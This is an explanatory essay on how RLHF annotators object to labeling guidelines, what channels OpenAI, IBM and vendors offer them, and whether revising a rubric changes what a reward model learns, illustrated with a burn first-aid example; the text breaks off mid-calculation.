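# How annotators contest labeling guidelines, and whether changing the rubric answers their objection

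## What annotators are asked, and how they can object to it

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge what their systems write. These annotators (many papers call them labelers or raters) compare answers to the same request, score single answers, correct them, or write their own. They work from a guideline, the written instructions for the task. The rubric states the criteria for judging an output, and can be part of the guideline or a separate list. Many annotators work for a vendor, a company that employs or contracts them on behalf of the AI developer.

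An annotator may find a rule in the guideline unclear or think it wrong. Some projects give annotators a way to say so, and some developers have changed their guidelines during the work. It is harder to establish whether such a change answers the annotator's objection, because most published accounts come from the developers who ran the projects.

### From a written guideline to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers to requests. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well.

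*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is old, but it is one of the fullest public accounts of how a guideline is used in this process. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and its researchers wrote the instructions. For each request, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 requests and used its scores to train the final system. The reward model never received the text of the guideline, so the rules influenced it only through the contractors' rankings.

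A single instruction may still have made InstructGPT hedge more. When a user asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model wrote a paragraph about the many unpredictable factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from their instruction to contractors to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty. Contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers did not test this explanation by training a second model without the instruction.

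### The comparison formula

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of comparisons between two items:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B. r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers to the same request, and they can be any number, positive or negative. exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when A's score is one point higher, and 0.88 when it is two points higher.

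Lambert notes that only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score therefore places an answer above or below other answers, under whatever rule the annotators followed when they chose, and is not an absolute measure of quality.

In training, the developer adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices that annotators made. If seven out of ten annotators choose A, the lead that fits best is about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 7/3. The three votes for B only make A's lead smaller. Actual reward models can miss even that reduction. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs on which annotators split with pairs on which they largely agreed, and found that reward models gave the favoured answer a similar lead in both groups, even after training on every annotator's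 label. Often the training data contains no split to learn from. Most InstructGPT comparisons came from one contractor each to limit costs, although contractors who judged the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time.

### Rubrics applied by AI judges

Language models that score outputs against a rubric, called AI judges, now do part of this work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the practice from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applies one fixed list of principles to every request, to rubrics made for a single request.

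*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version for medicine and science. Each request has its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, each weighted by type: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls the answer should avoid. In the most explicit variant, an AI judge marks every item as met or unmet. The reward, which replaces the reward model's score, is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. For example, an answer that meets one essential and one optional item but misses one important item earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

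Language models also wrote these rubrics, working from reference answers. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations, models trained with such rubrics scored 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for models trained with human-written rubrics. When the rubric-writing model had no reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. The process still used expert knowledge, but that knowledge could come from the reference answers, without anyone comparing outputs by hand.

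Under this arrangement, the text of a disputed rule goes into the calculation of the reward without a contractor in between. Correcting the text does not guarantee correct scores, however. Shan and Shao point out that wording and formatting can alter the scores, and Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that results varied substantially when they trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five different AI judges.

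Human comparisons are still in use. When *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of human preferences, appeared in 2025, developers were already using rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. The dataset's documentation notes that the same developers stressed the need for human feedback in other areas.

### Disagreement inside the question and disagreement with it

In an invented example, a user has burned a hand on a stove and asks what to do. The rubric includes the line "For medical questions, prefer the answer that sends the user to a professional." Answer A is just to see a doctor. Answer B is to hold the burn under cool running water, cover it loosely and then see a doctor. The project's reviewers take the line to favour A, because B puts treatment before the referral. One annotator lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic. She thinks A leaves people in her position with nothing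 to do on the way, and that a rule rewarding it is bad.

Suppose a colleague of hers chooses B because he thinks it makes the more convincing referral. He accepts the rule but disagrees with the others about which answer satisfies it, which is disagreement inside the question. The annotator who lives far from a clinic may agree with the reviewers that A wins under the rule as they read it. She objects to the rule itself, which is disagreement with the question.

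The example resembles real instructions. For its final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. They could rate a much more helpful output higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice. A contractor who thought this exception for helpfulness should cover first aid would have had the same kind of objection. Nothing in the published account shows that anyone raised it.

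A comparison form has no place for an objection to the guidelines. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference dataset usually stores the request, the preferred response and the rejected response. Some datasets add ratings, rankings or written critiques. The InstructGPT form had a quality rating from 1 to 7, a column of yes/no boxes (including one for whether the output gave harmful advice), a ranking and a skip button. Every field except the skip button was for describing the outputs, and none was for commenting on the instructions.

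The annotator in the example can follow the rule and choose A, but then her record looks like everyone else's. If she chooses B, her record looks like that of the colleague who found B the better referral, or of someone who clicked the wrong button, and it counts as a vote for B under a rule she rejects. She could also mark a tie or skip the item, but OpenAI dropped ties before training the reward model, and a skipped item yields no comparison.

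More annotators per item would give a better estimate of how many people choose B, but would not reveal why. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people read identical questions differently and sometimes answer without holding any real opinion, so developers should check what the responses measure before combining them. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such filtering is a reasonable defence against careless answers, but it could work badly for an annotator who objects to the rule. If she applies the rule on some days and her own judgment on others, she may look careless. If she chooses B every time, she passes the check, but the developer learns only that she prefers B and not her reason, which matters more.

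A survey about the job can miss the same thing. OpenAI surveyed its contractors, and all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. The annotator in the example could also agree, because the rule is clear to her.

### Query, dispute and proposal

To object to a rule, then, an annotator has to send a message outside the form, and somebody has to read it. Such messages differ in what they ask for:

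- A **query** is a question about what a rule means or whether it covers a case. "Answer B also sends the user to a doctor. Does it satisfy the rule?"
- A **dispute** is a claim that a rule is wrong, contradictory or harmful. "This rule rewards answers that are useless to people who cannot reach a clinic today."
- A **proposal** is a suggested replacement. "Prefer answers that give safe first steps and then tell the user when to see a professional."

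The developer can settle the query with a clarification, which is a change or answer that makes the rule easier to apply without changing its aim, such as "No, choose the answer that only refers." Annotators will then probably agree more often on pairs like this one, but the dispute will remain. To address the dispute, the developer would have to reconsider the rule and either revise what annotators are to reward or give reasons for keeping the rule. Philosophers call this kind of response uptake.

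In practice, the types can be hard to tell apart. An annotator who is unsure of her standing may phrase a dispute as a question: "Does this rule apply even where there is no clinic?" A project manager can truthfully reply that it does and mark the matter as closed. Counts of questions received and answered are therefore weak evidence that annotators can contest the rules.

### Evidence that the question shapes the disagreement

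In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same data labeled several times to test whether annotators disagree mainly because some items are hard, or whether the wording of the task matters too. They took 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with a conversation and two possible responses. Thirty-three graduate students at the University of Birmingham labeled the items, two students to each. In one format they rated each response alone from 1 to 5. In the other they chose between the two responses, or neither, and recorded how much better their choice was. The same students worked on the same items in both formats, at different times and in a new order.

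Most of the results use weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Two students rating single responses | kappa 0.48 |
| Two students comparing responses | kappa 0.43 |
| Labels from one format against the other, on which response is better | kappa 0.50 |
| The same, on how much better it is | kappa 0.54 |
| Overlap between the most contested items in the two formats | 0.25 |
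| Overlap between items contested among students and among language models | below 0.07 |

Overall agreement among the students was about the same in both formats, which does not support the common belief that comparisons produce cleaner data than ratings. However, only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided the students in one format did so in the other, and the correlation between the two patterns of disagreement was 0.2. Removing the contested items raised agreement within each format to 0.70 or more, but agreement between the formats rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item.

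They also took labels from language models, whose agreement with one another was mostly above 0.8. High agreement among models therefore did not show that they had identified the same hard cases as people. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones agreed more with the students in the main experiment, so the figures may not hold for the much larger AI judges now in use.

The finding about formats needs some caution. No student used the same format twice, so part of the shift may come from people changing their minds between sessions. With two annotators per item, one person changing their mind can also determine whether an item counts as contested. The students all came from one course, and they were deliberately given generic instructions to judge "quality" by whatever they took the word to mean.

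The study is only indirectly relevant to the annotator with the burn example, because Dsouza and Kovatchev changed the answer format, not the content of any rule. In a direct test, the same people would judge the same medical answers under the referral rule and then under her replacement, and say which rule they thought was right. Ouyang and colleagues had already called in 2022 for more study of how different sets of instructions affect the data and the resulting model.

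## Chat rooms, office hours and questions relayed through a vendor

Developers have described taking annotators' questions, disputes and proposals through chat rooms, office hours, video calls, comment boxes and weekly meetings with a vendor's representative. These channels differ in who may speak, who answers, who decides whether the guideline changes, and what record is kept.

The most detailed early descriptions come from three OpenAI papers published between 2020 and 2022. They describe work with small teams and now-obsolete models, and don't show how OpenAI deals with annotators today. A 2025 study by IBM researchers covers a more recent project, in which one group of annotators could talk to the researchers and another had to go through a vendor.

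### OpenAI's channels from 2020 to 2022

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a project to train models to summarize Reddit posts. In an earlier project, annotators had chosen summaries that they thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor. To avoid a repeat, the team stayed in close contact with its annotators, whom it recruited through Upwork and the vendors Scale and Lionbridge. Annotators could ask clarifying questions and discuss difficult comparisons with one another in a shared chat room. Researchers also held office hours and occasionally video-called individual annotators to discuss disagreements.

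An annotator who asks about an odd rule in a shared chat room can find out that others have the same trouble with it, and everyone sees the answer. On a call she has more time to explain her objection, but her colleagues won't learn the outcome unless somebody writes it down.

A few annotators had some influence before there was a guideline. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a small number of annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements. They then drafted instructions for the larger group. In another task, annotators scored summaries on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions for that task included answers to common questions from the first few people to try it. This is the paper's clearest case of annotators' messages leading to new text in a guideline. The new text clarified criteria that the researchers had already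 chosen.

The project's website also had space for annotators to explain a decision or "express concerns with the question", which most comparison forms lack. "The question" probably meant the comparison on the screen, but an annotator could have used the space to write about a rule. The team could move everything from the website into a central database, so a typed comment left a more durable record than a remark on a call. Stiennon and colleagues do not report how often annotators used the space, who read the comments or whether anything changed as a result.

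Many of the same annotators later worked on summaries of novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) report in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that a second annotator often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first annotator could then respond. Annotators and researchers also exchanged feedback over Slack, a workplace chat service.

Being able to respond gives annotators some protection against mistaken corrections. If a reviewer tells the annotator from the burn example that she should have chosen answer A, she can explain why she chose B. But her explanation goes to a colleague who did not write the rule. Wu and colleagues do not say who settled such exchanges or whether any led to a change in the guideline.

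At least one rule in that project gave annotators good grounds for a dispute. The model summarized short passages of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At the higher levels, annotators had to judge a summary only against the lower-level summaries it was based on, even if these were confusing or contradicted each other. Wu and colleagues write that they would have preferred to let annotators consult the original text. They kept the simpler rule because their models could take in only a limited amount of text, and the alternative would have complicated their software and made the task somewhat harder for annotators. An annotator who disputed the rule would deserve to hear those reasons, but the reasons appear in an appendix written for other researchers, and it is not clear whether any annotator had complained or received an explanation.

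Wu and colleagues also collected free-form notes on the task at various points. They describe the notes as supplementary data for future experiments and state that they did not affect the main work. The notes may have dealt mostly with particular texts, and Slack messages may have had more influence. Still, this is a documented case of a project that kept people's comments on the task without acting on them.

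For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues again answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small because close communication is easier with a few people who do the task full-time. The researchers who wrote the instructions also answered questions about edge cases, and they acknowledge that the model therefore reflects their preferences as well as the contractors'.

This works well for queries because the person who answers wrote the rule, knows what it is for and can correct the text. But the same person also hears complaints about the rule, so it works less well for disputes. None of the three papers describes anyone else an annotator could turn to.

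Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions when they found them confusing or inconsistent, and as they better understood what they wanted to measure. Early in the project, for instance, contractors had to judge whether an output was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. This was a revision, since contractors now judged something different. The complaint may well have started with the contractors, who had to do the speculating, but Ouyang and colleagues do not mention who first raised the problem.

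None of the five statements in the researchers' satisfaction survey concerned whether a contractor who had raised a problem was satisfied with the answer. Of the 19 contractors who responded, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and all were glad to have done the task. Some praised the researchers' helpfulness and communication. These are good signs for the working relationship, but the survey was voluntary, and fewer than half of the contractors hired for the project took part.

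### Agreement as a condition of keeping the job

The researchers in the chat room also measured how often annotators agreed with them. In the Reddit project, new annotators completed a paid training round and stayed only if they met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers. On some training comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Once they started the main work, 10–20% of their questions came from a shared pool, which let the team compare annotators with one another. Researchers occasionally did the task too, so they could compare the annotators' answers with their own. They kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the lowest performers.

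The thresholds follow from how Stiennon and colleagues defined the task. They wanted summaries that were as good as possible by their own judgment, and hired annotators because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. By this definition, an annotator who consistently prefers a different kind of summary is making mistakes, however good her reasons are.

On comparisons between summaries from one of their models, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (± 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (± 4). Guessing would give 50%. The margins overlap, so the difference between the two rates may be due to chance. The researchers had set the criteria themselves, yet they disagreed with each other on about a quarter of these comparisons. In cases that researchers had discussed with each other, agreement was about 95%.

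Discussion evidently settled most of the researchers' differences, but the figure doesn't show whether one side was persuaded or gave way. Researchers are colleagues and can change each other's minds, while an annotator on a video call is talking to someone who can dismiss her. There is no comparable figure for agreement after those calls.

An agreement threshold can penalize an annotator for expressing an objection through her votes. Suppose she normally agrees with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and a rule she rejects decides a tenth of them. If she votes against the rule every time and keeps her usual rate on the rest, her overall agreement falls to about 69% (0.9 × 77%). That is below the soft cutoff of 75% that OpenAI used to screen candidates for InstructGPT, and it would put her job at risk under a similar standard. If she follows the rule and objects in the chat room instead,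 her rate stays at 77%.

Selecting annotators by agreement could therefore help the developer hear disputes properly, because it discourages annotators from protesting through their votes and leaves the chat room as the place to object. This only works if annotators believe that speaking up will not count against them. Stiennon and colleagues told annotators that their demographic survey would not affect hiring or firing, but they describe no similar assurance for the chat room, the office hours or the calls. An annotator could reasonably worry that challenging the criteria will look like an inability to apply them.

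Even with a firm assurance, the threshold would favour people who already judge much as the researchers do, and such people probably have fewer objections. A quiet chat room may only mean that the people most likely to object did not get through training. None of the three papers gives a count of disputes or mentions a clarification tracker, the running log of questions and answers that some projects keep.

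It is also unclear how much selecting annotators for agreement improves the data. When Stiennon and colleagues left out annotators with poorer agreement, the reward model did not improve, and their attempts to filter the data generally made the model less accurate. Annotators who had failed the initial threshold presumably contributed little to this dataset, so the result applies mainly to people who had passed. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI also hired a separate group without screening, to check whether the results held for other people. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened contractors, though the comparison is rough because the screening also tested how well candidates recognized and handled sensitive content.

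OpenAI also left part of its standard unwritten, which makes disputes harder. The Reddit guideline listed six qualities of a good summary, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and gave more weight to those near the top. In it, OpenAI told annotators that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and that they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback. An annotator could dispute the order of the list, but it is harder to dispute a trade-off she learned by seeing which summaries the researchers chose, because the guideline doesn't state it.

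Shorter guidelines make this problem worse. If a guideline leaves nearly everything to annotators' judgment, they have little to dispute and can apply their own views. But if the developer then grades them against its own choices, they are being judged by a rule they cannot read.

Stiennon and colleagues also watched for "labeler drift", a gradual change in the criteria that annotators use. Most batches included comparisons between model-written summaries and the original human ones, and a change in how often annotators preferred one kind would have suggested drift. The rate stayed roughly constant, but if it had changed, the researchers would still have had to ask annotators why.

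### Direct and relayed questions at IBM

In the OpenAI projects, annotators who passed the selection could reach the researchers. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators who could reach the researchers with annotators who could not, over about a year from May 2024. Seven internal annotators worked for IBM, as did the researchers who designed the task. These annotators could contact the researchers by email, Slack or video call and got immediate, personal replies.

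Forty external annotators worked through a vendor and had no direct contact with the researchers. They could send questions to a vendor representative, who met the researchers every week. The researchers replied in batches, and the representative could choose how to pass the replies on.

A representative who relays an annotator's objection may answer it without forwarding it, or tone it down to avoid annoying a client. The reply also goes through the representative, and may reach the annotator late or as general advice to the whole group. Rosenthal and colleagues do not report that any of this happened, but they would have had difficulty noticing it from their side.

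Both groups talked with a chatbot to produce material for testing such systems. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searched a collection of documents and based its answers on the passages it found. An annotator wrote a question, marked which passages were relevant, searched for better ones and corrected the chatbot's answer before asking the next question. The researchers wanted conversations that were difficult for the chatbot, so they valued frequent corrections and a wide range of passages.

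In a small pilot, both groups wrote questions that were too easy. The researchers told them so and added explanations and examples to the instructions. The table gives the averages per conversation in the pilot and in the main task. A turn is one question with its answer.

| | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main task | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 33 | 53 | 491 | 127 |
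| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Corrected answers | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The two groups were close in the pilot and far apart in the main task, which is the study's best evidence that the way the researchers worked with each group made a difference. Some of the gap, however, comes from internal conversations having nearly twice as many turns. Dividing the averages by the number of turns shows that internal annotators corrected about 92% of answers and found about 2.3 different passages per turn, compared with about 71% and 1.7 for external annotators. The internal group still did better by these measures, but by much less than the totals suggest.

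Internal annotators then reviewed conversations from both groups. They accepted 87% of the internal conversations (110 of 127) and 69% of the external ones (173 of 251). The external rate is inflated because the vendor's own quality team had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations. If the 251 were typical of those that passed the vendor's check, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks. The reviewers also accepted 72% of the conversations generated by a language model, although these drew on a narrower range of passages.

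### Other explanations for the gap

The groups differed in pay as well as in direct contact, and pay is probably the most serious alternative explanation. Internal annotators earned an hourly wage, so they lost no money by taking longer over a conversation. External annotators were paid only for accepted conversations and might have to redo a weak one without extra pay, so they had a reason to stop as soon as a conversation was good enough. All 7 internal annotators and 24 of the external annotators answered a survey in February 2025. All the internal annotators said that a conversation took them at least 45 minutes, while most of the external annotators said that it took less.

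The internal group was also more experienced. Five of the seven had worked as annotators for at least five years, while 16 of the 24 external respondents had done so for less than three. The internal group also did a small extra pilot with some real-time feedback before the main task, so it had more training as well as an easier way to ask questions.

Internal annotators reviewed work by their own group, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have preferred it, which would bias the acceptance rates. They checked the external conversations against automatic comments, which the software added when a conversation had, for example, too few corrections or too narrow a range of passages. Of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, 74% had at least one such comment, which suggests that the reviewers had real grounds, but 60% of those they accepted had one too.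 Reviewers could repair a conversation and then accept it, and the automatic comments alone do not explain which ones they chose to repair.

Rosenthal and colleagues state that this was a real project, not a controlled experiment. To isolate the effect of direct contact, a developer would have to take annotators from the same vendor, on the same pay, and give only some of them access to the researchers. The reviewers should not know who wrote what.

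Some survey answers do fit the idea that relayed explanations were less effective. When asked in what order they carried out the steps of a turn, all seven internal annotators gave the order the researchers intended. Some external annotators did not, including 3 of the 10 who had each produced more than 100 conversations. All that practice had not corrected their mistake, but a direct conversation might have done so early on.

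Automated hints are a weaker answer to the lack of contact with researchers. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that software can supply some of the feedback that researchers cannot give in person, and they point to the hints that appeared while annotators worked. When annotators rated how much the quality of their conversations would suffer without the hints, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), the internal group averaged 4.29 and the external group 2.88. The external group had the least contact and should have needed the hints most, yet valued them less. Also, a hint only flags a broken rule, and an annotator cannot use it to argue that the rule is a bad one.

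### Complaints from one group, instructions for another

Rosenthal and colleagues never received any feedback from the external annotators about the quality of the tutorials. But in the early phases, many of the faults in the external group's conversations came from the same problems that internal annotators had reported directly, such as how to use the software to find a sufficiently varied set of passages. The lack of feedback therefore did not show that the tutorials were fine. This is the most important finding for annotators' objections, and it does not depend on the acceptance rates.

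Some external annotators may not have commented on the tutorials because they didn't realize they had misunderstood the task. Others may have asked the representative, or decided that complaining was a waste of time when they were paid only for accepted conversations. The study cannot separate these possibilities, or the effect of the relay from that of wider conditions at the vendor. But it does show that when complaints have to go through a representative, a lack of them is poor evidence that a guideline is clear.

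Only the seven internal annotators had access to the researchers, so the researchers used their feedback for the forty external annotators too. The researchers had already found that the external group needed fuller materials, and had made video tutorials from the original slides. They then used the internal annotators' complaints to improve both the videos and the external group's written guidelines. This was quick, and it probably saved external annotators from spending unpaid time on conversations that reviewers would have rejected.

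That can work for clarifications. If a sentence confuses a veteran annotator who can ask about it the same day, it will probably confuse a newcomer too. All the examples Rosenthal and colleagues give are clarifications of how to do what the researchers wanted.

It is less suitable for disputes, because the two groups were in different positions. For example, the software automatically required a conversation with *n* questions to have at least 2 × (*n* − 1) different relevant passages, or eight passages for five questions. A user who asks five closely related questions about one document might never need that many, so an annotator could argue that the rule penalizes realistic conversations. An internal annotator who falls short loses some time, but IBM pays her for it. An external annotator might have to redo the work without pay. External annotators therefore have more reason to dispute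 the rule than the internal group that would raise it for them.

Researchers did not always treat a complaint as an objection, even when annotators had direct access to them. One internal annotator wrote in the survey that the task involved "way too much reading and re-reading". The instructions required annotators to read all the passages attached to an answer, so the remark can be understood as an objection to how much the task demanded. Rosenthal and colleagues instead cite it as evidence that careful work takes time. They add that no external annotator expressed this concern, and they link the external group's faster, less careful work to its distance from the researchers.

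For future projects, Rosenthal and colleagues recommend keeping the division of labour. The internal group would help refine the guidelines quickly, the external group would take on simpler, more specific tasks, and the internal group would then review and edit the results. They have good practical reasons, since external annotators produced far more material and internal annotators could improve it. But the annotators with a say in the guidelines would also decide whether other people's work meets them. The external annotators would do most of the work and would still have to send any objection through the vendor.

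## From an annotator's question to a changed instruction

Suppose the annotator's objection in the burn example reaches the people who run the project. Before it can affect the model, somebody has to log it, recognize it as a dispute, decide to change the rule, edit the guideline and tell the other annotators. Somebody also has to deal with the labels produced under the old rule.

Three guides to running annotation projects cover most of these steps. *Writing great instructions*, from the vendor Mercor, advises researchers who write instructions for annotators. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) draws on a Bloomberg workshop with more than 30 experienced project managers. *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (Greene, 2021) proposes a scorecard from Adobe for comparing vendors. All three are recommendations, so they are weak evidence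 of what projects actually do.

### Logging and triage

Mercor expects annotators and researchers to find many problems early in a project. The most common arrangement it sees is a "Clarification tracker", a spreadsheet of clarifications and their outcomes. Annotators add entries directly or through a form. Leads from the vendor and the customer then discuss each entry and answer the annotators. Mercor gives no figures for how many projects work this way.

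Mercor warns against leaving changes in a Slack channel, because newcomers then struggle to catch up. A tracker also makes an unanswered message harder to overlook, because its entry still has no outcome listed. Annotators who can open the spreadsheet can check whether others have raised the same point. Those who can only submit a form may not learn what happened to an entry unless a lead replies.

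The format suits queries better than disputes, though. A lead working through a list of clarifications can write "Choose A" beside the burn annotator's dispute and close the entry. Mercor also suggests the tracker can serve as the project's first FAQ. Her dispute might then reappear as "Should I choose the referral even if the user lives far from a clinic? Yes." New annotators would take this as settled guidance, so her dispute would have made the rule firmer. A separate column for disputes, with space for the reasons behind each answer, would make this less likely.

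Greene grades vendors' practices as Excellent, Good, Poor or Unacceptable. Giving annotators no way to ask questions is Unacceptable, and using a shared spreadsheet is Poor because it is separate from the task. For a grade of Excellent, the annotation tool must handle both the questions and the client's responses, and the vendor must pay annotators for time spent on feedback. Such pay would have mattered to IBM's external annotators, who earned money only for accepted conversations. Keeping questions inside the tool probably helps most with queries, because the reader can see the item that prompted the question. A dispute concerns every item the rule covers, so a shared list may be a better place for it.

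On some projects, managers may discourage such messages. Tseng and colleagues recommend answering annotators' questions promptly in writing, for example within 24 hours. But they advise against encouraging questions when the task calls for subjective judgment, or when managers have several people label the same item as a quality check, because extra guidance would skew the results. Comparisons of chatbot answers often meet both conditions. The advice makes sense for a question such as "Is A better here?", since the manager's answer would replace the annotator's judgment. But an annotator who thinks a rule is harmful isn't asking for help with her choice, and discouraging questions would also keep her from objecting. For the training period, Tseng and colleagues suggest an alternative that would give her a chance to speak, a debrief after annotators have finished a number of items.

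Annotators can also object to a rule in their written explanations. In Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, annotators rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain each ranking in terms of those criteria. An annotator who thinks accuracy should come first could say so in her explanation, but her objection would reach the leads only if somebody searched the explanations for objections to the rules.

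### Who decides, and how much feedback it takes

No annotator takes part in the decision that Mercor describes. The three stakeholders that Tseng and colleagues name are the managers of the product, the engineering and the annotation project. Tseng and colleagues want one person to own the guideline, usually the annotation project manager. Greene expects the vendor to get the client's agreement to any change. It makes sense to involve these people, since they know what the data is for and the client pays for it. But the annotation project manager, who is best placed to present an annotator's case, also has to keep the project on schedule.

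Annotators can take part in setting requirements. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about annotation for automated driving. One interviewee described tool developers, annotators and product owners meeting before they finalized the requirements.

Tseng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change, which roughly match clarification and revision. An "update" explains the existing guideline further or adds examples, and earlier labels stay valid. A "modification" alters or contradicts the guideline, so it affects the validity of earlier labels. They think a change may be warranted when there is "widespread confusion" about how to apply labels or handle particular cases. But managers should consider a modification only if the current guideline is not producing the output they want. All the stakeholders must then approve it, because reviewing,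 correcting or discarding old labels costs time and money.

The burn annotator would struggle to meet either test. She isn't confused, and if nine out of ten annotators apply the referral rule the same way, the others don't appear to be confused either. The labels are also what the managers wanted. A search for confusion would miss any of the other nine who dislike the rule but follow it.

Greene sets no threshold for changing a guideline, but recommends testing it with a small group of annotators before scaling up. On the scorecard, a vendor also rates "Poor" if it rejects minority opinions without trying to understand the disagreement. This standard would help the annotator more than a test for widespread confusion, because a single dissenting vote would be enough to start an inquiry. However, Greene lists it under annotator reliability, so a vendor might ask why she chose B and conclude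 only that she is unreliable.

Clarifications cost less, which gives managers a reason to prefer them. They can add a sentence explaining that B loses because it puts treatment before the referral, keep every old label, and record that they acted on feedback. If they accept her objection, they have to reopen work that the customer has already paid for. Late in a project, managers would accept that expense only if the complaint were unusually strong or they already doubted the rule.

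### The edit, the version number and the notice

Managers can accept an objection and still write a rule that only partly answers it. The burn annotator wanted answers with safe first steps to be rated higher, but the guideline's owner might write "First-aid steps are acceptable if the answer also refers the user to a professional." B would no longer lose points for including treatment, but the new text would give annotators no reason to rate it above A.

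The owner also has to change every other document that contains the rule. Mercor recommends a separate grading rubric for the people who review annotators' work. If the owner edits the guideline and forgets that rubric, reviewers will mark annotators down for following the new rule. Tseng and colleagues note that vendors sometimes keep their own detailed notes for training new annotators, and want project managers to check that the notes match the guideline.

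Mercor advises against continually editing one document. It recommends numbering major and minor versions, such as 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and keeping either a change log or a separate copy of each version. Greene rates a date or simple sequence number with a change log "Good" and semantic versioning "Excellent". Semantic versioning is a software convention in which developers change the first number to warn users that a new version is incompatible with earlier ones. For guidelines, an update would turn version 1.0 into 1.1, while a modification would turn it into 2.0, so everyone would know to check the old labels. If managers publish a modification as version 1.1, that check is easy to overlook.

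A change log, as Mercor describes it, tracks what changed and when. It does not have to include who raised the problem or why the leads agreed. An annotator who sees version 2.0 may not be able to tell whether the leads accepted her argument or changed the rule for another reason. If they rejected her dispute, it will not appear in the change log, and the tracker may be the only record of it.

Tseng and colleagues recommend that managers announce each change in writing to all annotators at once, with its effective date, a summary and its location in the guideline. Interviews by Saeeda and colleagues suggest that many projects fall short of this, as annotation teams often had to adapt to new requirements without updated documents or proper training. One interviewee complained that the software did not support a changed requirement, so even annotators who knew about it could not easily apply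 it.

The interviewees, mostly engineers, researchers and quality specialists, came from six companies and four research organizations. Saeeda and colleagues also found that companies used version-controlled guidelines, so the gap may be between the formal process and daily work. A late or missing notice would cause the same problem in comparing chatbot answers as in labeling objects on a road, though the jobs differ. A version number attached automatically by date identifies the guideline in force that day, which may not be the one the annotator had read.

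### One dissenting label and one changed rule

Suppose that ten annotators compare answers A and B under the old referral rule, and nine choose A. In the comparison formula, the lead that fits these votes best is:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

In a pool of 100 labels with the same split, changing one label from B to A would raise the lead only from 2.20 to 2.31. A reward model fitted to these labels scores A higher than B whichever one the annotator chooses.

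Now suppose that the managers adopt her proposal, and eight out of ten annotators choose B under the revised rule:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

The negative number means that B is ahead. But if the developer trains on equal numbers of old and new labels, A gets (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 55% of the votes, and its lead is ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20. The reward model still prefers A, although the guideline now favours B. Other mixtures give these results:

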